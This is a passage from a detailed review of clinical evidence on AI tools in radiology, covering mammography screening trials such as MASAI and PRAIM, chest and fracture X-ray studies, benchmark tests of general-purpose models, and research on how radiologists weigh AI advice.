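The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is easy to misread because the AI group had 65 more cancers in total than the control group. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The groups were random and almost equal in size, so about as many women in each should have had a tumour. The software must therefore have led radiologists to some tumours that would not have been diagnosed within two years in the control group. Some of these would have been found at the next screening, and others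 perhaps never.

Both kinds raise sensitivity. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 of 431, or 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the larger number of cancers found at screening. The next round should help to explain the extra cancers. If radiologists were finding the same cancers earlier, they should find fewer in the AI group in that round. The published results cover only one round.

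No trial of AI in mammography has yet shown an effect on deaths. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", but MASAI did not show that AI lowers that rate. The result is still strong for a programme short of radiologists, because Swedish radiologists using AI could do 44% fewer reads and find more cancers, without more false alarms or a large increase in interval cancers.

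### Radiologists made every decision

MASAI tested AI together with radiologists, not AI alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and only radiologists could recall a woman. The software gave its top score of 10 to 3,800 women in the AI group, but radiologists recalled only 1,110 women from the whole group, some because of reported symptoms. If the software had recalled everyone with a score of 10, the recall rate would have been more than three times as high. Radiologists had instructions to recall the most suspicious 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them. The specificity of 98.5% therefore describes the radiologists and the software working together.

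At the safety check, radiologists had found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000. This does not show that low-scoring examinations can safely go unread. A single radiologist read each one after seeing its low score, and the count leaves out any cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed. No group of women in the trial went without a human reader. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

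The radiologists were also experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had read breast images for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Less experienced readers tend to raise more false alarms and might find it harder to overrule the software. Lång and colleagues warned that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software once they believe it is safe, but a 20-month trial might end before that happens.

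All the mammograms came from one model of GE machine, and one AI product scored them. The Swiss comparison of scanners showed that the same software can behave very differently on another manufacturer's images. The researchers recorded no data on race or ethnicity because Swedish clinics do not routinely collect them. Up to 35% of the women invited had an immigrant background, so the participants were probably diverse, but nobody can check whether the software worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

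Hospitals buying Transpara now may get a different version from the one in the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. An update can therefore flag more of the cancers radiologists already find without flagging more of the ones they miss. Lång and colleagues are keeping the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions on them.

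### Germany: a larger study without randomisation

The German PRAIM study addresses several of MASAI's limitations. It included 461,818 women at 12 sites, 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. It tested Vara's software, which has the "normal" tags and late warnings described earlier. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and an examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them had used the software. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for Vara, reported that 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 women compared with 38.3 without.

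These figures are statistical estimates that rely on a large correction, because nobody assigned the women at random. For each examination, the radiologists chose whether to open Vara's viewer, and they could see the software's "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software had better tools for studying a suspicious area. This put more of the easy mammograms in the AI group and more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers discovered this only during the study and had to abandon their original analysis.

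In the raw counts, 6.4 cancers per 1,000 were detected in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a gain of about 8%. The AI group also had a higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. To correct for the radiologists' choices, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and how the software had tagged them. They could do this because the software had also scored the control group's mammograms in the background. After the correction, the gain in detection more than doubled, and the AI group's recall rate was slightly lower than the control group's.

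The method is sensible and passed several checks. For example, when the researchers applied it to a made-up intervention that could have no effect, the estimated difference was close to zero. But the method can only correct for the causes they identified. Randomisation also balances causes nobody has thought of, so MASAI's 29% deserves more confidence than PRAIM's 17.6%, even though PRAIM included four times as many women.

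PRAIM raises a stronger concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 and made up more than half of the total increase, compared with less than a third in MASAI. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Grade 3 invasive cancers, the fastest-growing, fell from 0.8 to 0.6, although the grade was missing more often in the AI group, which might explain some of the drop. Eisemann and colleagues had no interval cancer results when they published, and said it would take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether the additional detections helped.

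### Stockholm, Korea and other comparisons

ScreenTrustCAD, at a Stockholm hospital, avoided the problem of comparing different women by reading every mammogram in several ways. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI tool independently assess the mammograms of 55,581 women. Suspicion from any of the three sent the case to a consensus meeting, where radiologists could see the software's findings and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers then worked out which cancers each combination of readers would have caught. Healthcare in Europe gives the counts:

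| Readers | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI only | 861 | 246 |

In one trial, a radiologist working with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with fewer recalls. The hospital then replaced one of the two readers with the software.

In the last row, AI alone has almost as many cancers as the other readings, with about half the recalls. Radiologists at the consensus meeting chose those 861 women for recall, after dismissing the software's other alarms. The row therefore shows how well AI can select cases for radiologists to discuss, but gives little evidence of what would happen with no radiologist involved. The radiologists in this trial read alongside a human colleague, and they may read differently with only a machine. The counts also exclude interval cancers, which would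 reveal what all three readers missed.

Detection rose by 29% in MASAI but only by about 4% in Stockholm. Hernström and colleagues point to the different software and to the timing of its advice. In MASAI, radiologists saw the scores and marks while reading, whereas in Stockholm the software worked separately and radiologists saw its findings only at the meeting. If the timing explains the gap, a hospital that uses AI only as a second reader is unlikely to see MASAI's gain. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches in a randomised trial.

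Korea's AI-STREAM is more relevant to countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram. In this prospective study at several hospitals, radiologists read each mammogram first without AI and then with it. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of AI-Assisted Mammography and the Systemic Immune-Inflammation Index* cites it as evidence that AI works in real practice. Among 24,543 women, breast radiologists found 123 cancers on their own and 140 with AI, or 5.0 and 5.7 per 1,000, while the recall rate stayed at about 4.5%. Both readings covered the same women, which avoids the selection problem seen in Germany. However, the radiologists always used AI on the second reading, so they might have found some of the 17 additional cancers just by looking again. They may also have been less careful on the first reading because they knew AI would help on the second.

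Other European studies point the same way but have weaker designs. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues describe, two readers used AI on the examinations of 11,998 women, and the researchers compared the results with those of similar women screened earlier. For ordinary mammograms, cancer detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 and recalls from 6.2% to 6.6%. After Danish screening introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in the meantime, such as new staff, new machines or a different mix of women.

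These studies have different flaws, so the rise in detection across all of them is some evidence that the increase is real. But overdiagnosis also raises detection, and more studies of the same kind would not show how many of the additional cancers would have caused harm.

Recent British studies have mostly measured what the software would have done. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The software had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities are well below MASAI's, mainly because the long follow-up also counts cancers that appeared up to three years later. The software flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but nobody knows whether radiologists would have accepted those flags. Kelly and colleagues also ran the software live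 at 12 sites, on 9,266 cases, but it did not affect anyone's care. In the Aberdeen study described earlier, the software's flags did change decisions, but the study had no control group.

The same problem limits studies of past mammograms elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, which suggested that AI triage could cut human reading by about 70% and miss only 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Such an analysis can count the known cancers that the software would have missed, but it can't show how radiologists would have read the remaining examinations. It also can't show whether a woman flagged only by the software had a tumour, because nobody called her back to check.

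### From two readers to one

Most of this evidence comes from countries with double reading. American hospitals, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, need to know whether a radiologist does better with AI than without it. MASAI did not test this, because it had no group in which one radiologist read without AI. The gain in detection could be larger in the United States because there is no second reader to catch mistakes, or smaller because radiologists already recall many more women. The recall rate was about 2% in Sweden, compared with roughly 10% in the United States, so a tool that leaves false alarms unchanged in Sweden could raise or lower them considerably in an American clinic.

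American specialists made similar points in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026). Amy Patel said that studies with single readers are needed before the results can be generalised. Wendie Berg noted that insurers do not reimburse the cost of AI, which makes it hard to persuade health systems to invest. Medicare paid for CAD, the predecessor of AI, before large studies had tested it, but AI is not reimbursed despite support from a randomised trial.

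One American before-and-after study examined tomosynthesis screening in which one radiologist read each examination. It compared examinations from September 2021 to May 2022 with those from August to December 2022, when radiologists used an AI workflow. The radiologists had older CAD software in both periods, so the study measured what AI added to it. But the periods cover different months, and the women who attended may have differed too.

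Two large trials should provide better answers. One is EDITH, which the British government announced in February 2025 with plans to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. It is meant to test whether one specialist with AI can safely do the work of two, the same choice MASAI examined, but in a larger and more varied population. The Royal College of Radiologists said in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the trial was about to begin recruiting, and warned that it would not fix the immediate need for more radiologists.

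The American trial, PRISM, has $16 million in funding from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments and tests. It randomly assigns mammograms at seven academic medical centres either to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist using Transpara, the product tested in MASAI. PRISM should show whether AI improves reading by a single radiologist. Because a radiologist reads every mammogram, it will not show, and neither did MASAI, what happens when software reads mammograms alone. PRISM has not reported results yet.

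## What studies of chest and bone X-rays found

Chest X-rays are harder to study than mammograms because doctors usually order them for symptoms that many conditions could explain. In the mammography trials, radiologists looked for one disease, and a biopsy or later follow-up usually showed who had it. In LungIMPACT, a British trial reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a diagnosis of lung cancer followed 0.6% of chest X-rays, which is close to the rate of breast cancer in American mammography screening. But some of the other patients had an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung.

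Researchers often have no biopsy to confirm whether someone read a chest X-ray correctly, so they compare the reading with other radiologists' opinions, and those opinions differ. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), radiologists at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago graded the accuracy of colleagues' X-ray reports and were unanimous on only 61% of them.

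The person reading an X-ray may not be a radiologist. In Britain, radiographers, who take the images, can also train to report them. Emergency doctors often act on an X-ray before the final report arrives. Low-income countries have 1.9 radiologists per million people, compared with 97.9 in high-income countries, according to *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

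Studies of AI for X-rays measure three different things: how accurately people read a set of stored images, how soon the report is ready, and whether the patient is better off. More accurate readings or faster reports are often taken as evidence that patients are better off.

### Accuracy on stored images

In a reader study, the same people read a set of past X-rays with and without AI. Researchers often summarise accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen image with the disease as more suspicious than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

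Woznitza and colleagues cite two studies of radiologists reading chest X-rays. In one, with 6,006 images from a respiratory department, AI raised the radiologists' AUC from 0.861 to 0.886. In the other, with 2,568 images from several settings, it raised their AUC from 0.71 to 0.81. The software alone scored 0.96 in the second study, so the radiologists must have rejected a lot of correct advice. The test may also have overstated the software's accuracy, because researchers sometimes add extra abnormal cases to test sets. In a third study, of 563 emergency X-rays, AI made trainee doctors from outside radiology more accurate.

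Fracture software has also improved readers' accuracy in such tests. In *Improving Radiographic Fracture Recognition Performance and Efficiency Using Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Guermazi and colleagues had 24 readers, including radiologists and emergency doctors, read 480 examinations twice, at least a month apart. With AI, sensitivity rose from 64.8% to 75.2% and specificity from 90.6% to 95.6%, and readers were about six seconds faster per examination. Readings of the spine and shoulder showed no clear gain. In an earlier study of 600 adults by Duron and colleagues (2021), AI raised the sensitivity of six emergency doctors and six radiologists by 8.7 percentage points and their specificity by 4.1.

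Half of the examinations in the larger study showed a fracture, far more than an emergency department would normally see. Readers who expect so many fractures may search harder for them. Neither study followed patients to find out whether the additional fractures would have changed their treatment.

A randomised trial in Seoul comes closer to ordinary practice. Researchers divided 10,476 adults attending check-ups into two groups, one of which had AI-assisted readings, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening*. Radiologists using AI found more clinically significant lung nodules without a higher rate of false referrals. The trial took place at one hospital, and its participants were more like women at breast screening than patients in an emergency department.

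*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, December 2026) reports on a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays identified 209 undiagnosed lung cancers, or about one per 2,400 X-rays. To judge whether the search was worthwhile, a hospital would also need to know how many people had unnecessary CT scans and whether earlier treatment helped the patients whose cancers were found.

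### Why accuracy can fall at a new hospital

A neural network learns whatever separates the positive images from the negative ones in its training data, even if that has nothing to do with the disease. Zech and colleagues documented this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

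Networks could tell almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from. Rating every Mount Sinai image as more suspicious than every other image, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. This shortcut was useless in Indiana, where all the images came from one hospital network. The first score was therefore high partly because the researchers had mixed two very different groups of patients. Differences in machines and image processing can also lower a network's score, as they did in the Swiss mammography study.

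A poor result at a new hospital may also come from the way researchers calculated it. Earlier tests of qXR, the software used in LungIMPACT, had found high sensitivity and specificity, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. In the trial, its specificity for opacities (pale areas in the lungs) was only 40%, but researchers calculated this from the 28,261 X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed about at least one finding. The figure excludes about 65,000 X-rays on which they agreed, most of which would have counted in the software's favour. It is useful for understanding the disagreements, but it doesn't measure the tool's specificity in ordinary use.

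### Faster reports, but the same wait for a diagnosis

LungIMPACT tested whether reading the most suspicious X-rays first leads to faster diagnosis. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly chosen days, the software alerted staff to suspected abnormalities so that they could report those X-rays first. On the other days, staff worked in their usual order. Staff could see the software's marks every day, so the trial tested the effect of changing the order, not of having AI.

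| Median time from X-ray to | AI priority | Usual order |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis was similar. The estimate for time to diagnosis is compatible with anything from 17% faster to 16% slower, so the trial alone can't rule out a modest benefit. A large benefit is implausible because the reports came only 13 hours sooner. Even if all of that time had carried through to diagnosis, it would have shortened a 46-day wait by about 1%.

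Patients spent most of that time waiting for the next steps. Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." The national pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, ideally on the same day. In the whole trial, only 477 scans took place within 72 hours, 172 of them on the same day.

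An earlier study by members of the same team tested a faster pathway without AI. Radiographers reported each X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, but the study included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The LungIMPACT team presented interim results at a conference in 2024. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* then reported that patients got CT scans sooner, but the full trial did not confirm this. Glasgow has run a similar study with 87,000 chest X-rays in nine hospitals, but the University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* lists four of its six papers as still being written.

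Changing the order in which radiologists read X-rays could matter more when a patient needs treatment within minutes or hours. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues ran software in the background that looked for unexpected collapsed lungs needing urgent attention. It screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78, a little over one a day. Of those, 56 showed a collapsed lung. Radiologists had called the treating team about 33 cases that met the researchers' criteria, and the software caught 24 of them. Its flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while the radiologists' calls came after about 24 minutes.

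An earlier warning would have saved most patients less than half an hour, but it would have saved a few much more. One went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung, and staff called the patient back six hours later. Another, in hospital for suspected pneumonia, had a collapsed lung that the care team noticed only after 11 hours, when the patient's oxygen level dropped suddenly. The software could have warned staff earlier, but they never saw its flags, so the study doesn't show whether they would have acted on them.

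### Drafted reports

Northwestern also built a model that drafts a report on any X-ray, including bone X-rays, within seconds. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 reports written from drafts with the same number written earlier by the same radiologists. The average time per report fell from 189 seconds to 160, or by 15.5%. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change over the same period, so a department-wide speedup is unlikely to explain the drop. But the radiologists could decide when to use a draft and may have chosen simpler cases.

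Radiologists made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft in chest reports and 63 in other reports. Many of these edits were probably stylistic, so the figures don't show how many mistakes the radiologists caught.

Colleagues reviewed 400 reports written from drafts and 400 earlier ones written without them, not knowing which were which, and found no difference in accuracy or in the number of omissions. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written from drafts and 16 of the earlier ones. These results rule out a large fall in quality, but the review could have missed a rare and dangerous mistake. If drafts led to one additional serious error in every 200 reports, the reviewers would have seen only about two extra errors among the 400 reports written from drafts.

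Less experienced radiologists may benefit more from AI. In three Chinese hospitals, Bai and colleagues had two junior radiologists report each of 296 patients' chest X-rays, one with an AI draft and one without. The reports took 121 seconds with a draft and 148 without, an 18% reduction, and experts rated the AI-assisted reports higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12). A senior radiologist checked and finalised every report before doctors used it. The model was weaker at recognising subtle findings such as fractures, which a hurried reader could also easily miss.

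*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* describes a smaller experiment in which three radiologists each reported 50 chest X-rays with and without suggested text. Writing time fell by 7.8% overall, which could have been due to chance, and by 18% for complex reports. Radiologists who accepted more of the suggestions saved more time, up to 27%. That is a real gain if the suggestions are good, but a radiologist can also save time by accepting text without checking it.

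### Checking what the software finds

Detection tools can add work because somebody has to consider each finding and dismiss the wrong ones. In LungIMPACT, the software's findings differed from the report on 30% of X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays and found nothing that needed action in 81%. The other 4,994 had a finding that needed action, most often a minor matter for the family doctor. Not all of these were oversights, because the finding that needed action could be different from the one in dispute. The trial's abstract gives 6,750 instead of 4,994 because it includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

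A hospital that reviewed every disagreement, as the trial did for safety, would reread nearly a third of its chest X-rays. Ordinary use would take much less work. The experts counted about 28,000 false findings, or three for every ten X-rays in the trial, and staff said they could dismiss most of them quickly. At ten seconds each, false findings would add an average of three seconds per X-ray. More seriously, staff who dismiss so many false findings may start to dismiss correct ones, as happened with older mammography software.

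Among the 558 patients with lung cancer, both the report and the software called the X-ray abnormal for 450. Only the report did so for 22 patients and only the software for 53, while both called the X-ray normal for the remaining 33. The 53 patients flagged only by the software waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for those flagged by both. That 68-day difference is far larger than the 13 hours saved by changing the reading order.

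But the software flagged an X-ray as abnormal if it detected any of 29 findings, so some of the 53 flags may have been unrelated to the tumour. Some tumours may also have been too faint for any reader to report with confidence. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases where the reporter had clearly made an error. They plan to study these patients in more detail, which should show whether a better response to the flags could have led to earlier diagnoses.

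### General-purpose models

The tools described so far were built or adapted for medical images. General-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, can also interpret X-rays, and their scores have risen quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam* (RadLE), a test from Ashoka University in India, originally had 50 difficult cases, including CT and MRI scans as well as X-rays. In September 2025, radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51%, or 57% on average with a setting that gave it more time to reason. The cases are private, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

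*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and GPT-5 on 50 cases, only 13 of which were plain X-rays. On the X-rays, radiologists scored 89%, trainees 53% and GPT-5 31%. With so few cases, one more correct answer adds almost eight percentage points to a score.

A second version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models, followed in 2026. It also measures whether a model signals doubt when it might be wrong. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone. Several models would have scored much higher if they had expressed uncertainty more often.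 Signs of uncertainty matter more to a hospital than the ranking, because without them it can't tell which cases to send to a radiologist.

These tests provide little evidence of how a model would perform in ordinary work. Each case is hard and has a diagnosis to find, whereas most chest X-rays in a hospital are routine and many are normal. A model could do well on the test and still report disease in healthy people. The model also has to give only a diagnosis, while a radiologist has to report everything that matters on the image, including things nobody asked about.

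Scores can also depend on how the model phrases its answer. Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells radiology software, compared several models' written answers on its own X-ray test in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest, at 31.9%, possibly because it did not write in the expected format. Many of the original images had gone offline, leaving only 69 usable cases, which the company considered too few for a fair comparison.

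## How radiologists use AI advice and how review fails

Most hospitals rely on a radiologist to check an AI tool's output, however accurate the tool is. The radiologist may have information the software lacks, such as the patient's history, or may spot something it missed on the image. But a radiologist who accepts every output adds nothing, and overruling correct advice makes the result worse, so the check is worthwhile only if radiologists correct more mistakes than they introduce. Five radiology societies acknowledge in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies cast doubt on whether combining a human with an AI tool reliably improves accuracy.

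### Combining two opinions

Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine evidence. It starts with the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often that evidence occurs in people with the disease than in people without it.

In the American screening figures given earlier, 61 of 10,000 women had cancer, so the odds of cancer before the reading were about 1 to 163. Radiologists recalled 87% of the women with cancer and 9.8% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 9. A suspicious reading therefore raises the odds to about 1 to 18, or a 5% chance of cancer.

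Suppose software scores the same mammogram as high, medium or low. The percentages below are invented but consistent with the American figures.

| | High | Middling | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women with cancer | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| All women without cancer | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Suspicious to the radiologist, cancer | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Suspicious to the radiologist, no cancer | 20% | 40% | 40% |

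The radiologist and the software examine the same image, and a harmless shadow can mislead both. The software therefore gives high or medium scores much more often to healthy women whose mammograms worry the radiologist than to other healthy women.

The bottom two rows apply once the radiologist has found a mammogram suspicious. A high score is four times as common with cancer as without it, so it raises the odds of cancer to 4 to 18, or an 18% chance. A middling score is less common with cancer than without it (16% against 40%), so it lowers the chance to about 2%. The software gives most visible cancers a high score, so a middling score is more typical of a harmless shadow.

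| How the radiologist treats the score | Chance of cancer after a high score | After a middling score |
|---|---|---|
| Combines it correctly | 18% | 2% |
| Ignores it | 5% | 5% |
| Over-trusts it by counting it twice | 47% | 1% |
| Treats it as independent evidence | 40% | 10% |

A radiologist who treats the score as independent of their own reading uses the top two rows of the first table, where a high score multiplies the odds by 12 and a middling score doubles them. A middling score then makes the radiologist more worried, when it should have reassured them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. It is hard to avoid because the radiologist would need to know how often the shadows that mislead them also mislead the software.

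### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how far radiologists fall short of this ideal. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with AI predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

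The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each finding. Five chest specialists at another hospital assessed every patient, and the study treated their average opinion as the correct answer. The main analysis covered two broad findings: pale areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

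The researchers used three designs to separate the effect of AI from the effects of skill and memory. In the first, each radiologist read 60 patients once, 15 in each condition. In the second, each read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, each read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. In practice, radiologists with AI were on average no more accurate than radiologists without it. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The specialists who set the correct answers had also seen the history, which may partly explain why radiologists who saw it agreed with them more often.

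Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's estimates. The advice helped when the AI confidently predicted that a finding was absent, but did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out a finding less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes, the first of which was giving the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 therefore multiplied them by only about 1.8. On its own, this would have wasted some of the AI's information without making anyone less accurate, because radiologists' assessments would still have moved in the right direction.

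The radiologists' second mistake was treating the AI as independent evidence, which can move their estimates in the wrong direction. The table groups the readings by how this mistake should affect a radiologist's estimate. Error is the gap between that estimate and the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Predicted effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Measured change in error with AI |
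|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without overshooting | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| Right direction, but may overshoot | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

The large gain in a quarter of the readings roughly cancelled out the smaller losses in the rest. Sorting the readings this way relies on the researchers' statistical model, but the finding of no average gain does not, and that finding held when they defined the correct answer in other ways. It may not hold for newer tools, because CheXpert dates from 2019 and gave the radiologists only probabilities, with no marks on the image.

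### Giving each case to one or the other

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own reading, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI should decide each case. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per case and tried different costs for a missed diagnosis. For pale areas in the lungs, AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

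When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who had seen its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Radiologists also took 4% longer with AI, so there was little reason for them to read cases with it. If they combined the evidence correctly, however, many more cases would be best read by a radiologist with AI. The case against joint reading therefore depends on errors in how radiologists combine the evidence, which training might correct.

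The calculation also handles one finding at a time. A real chest X-ray report covers many findings, and the AI's result may be clear for the lungs but uncertain for the heart. A radiologist then has to open the image anyway, and the hospital saves little. The approach suits breast screening better because screening has only one main question.

Two of the researchers later worked with Alexander Wolitzky on a general method for dividing cases between people and AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested it on people who checked factual claims online. These participants also gave the AI too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they distrusted the AI. They made less effort when the AI was confident. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and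 gave people the rest along with its prediction. The X-ray experiment favoured withholding the prediction from most radiologists, but the two results conflict less than they seem to, because showing the prediction to the fact-checkers added almost nothing. In both studies, most of the benefit came from choosing whether a person or the AI decided each case.

### Who gains from the advice

AI can help some radiologists and harm others even when its average effect is zero. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 participants in the X-ray experiment across 15 findings. On the 100-point scale, AI's effect on individual radiologists' average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from a 5.6-point reduction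 to an 8.9-point increase.

Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists gained from AI advice. Neither did accuracy without AI, although hospitals might expect weaker readers to benefit most. Yu and colleagues showed that a statistical error can create that impression. A radiologist who happens to misread a case will probably do better the next time, with or without help, so if researchers measure skill and improvement on the same cases, the weakest readers will seem to gain the most. This pattern appeared when the researchers used the same cases for both measurements and disappeared when they used separate cases.

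The accuracy of the advice mattered more. Predictions within 20 points of the correct answer reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while predictions more than 80 points off increased it by about 17. Such bad predictions were rare, but radiologists often failed to recognise them. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with the tool on realistic cases before deciding whether to give them the tool. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) for the finding that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI.

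Other tools may help weaker readers more. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

Radiologists' use of advice also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half, while others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Either would increase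 agreement, so the agreement rate alone can't be used to tell which happened. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of how many clots radiologists missed.

### When the advice is wrong

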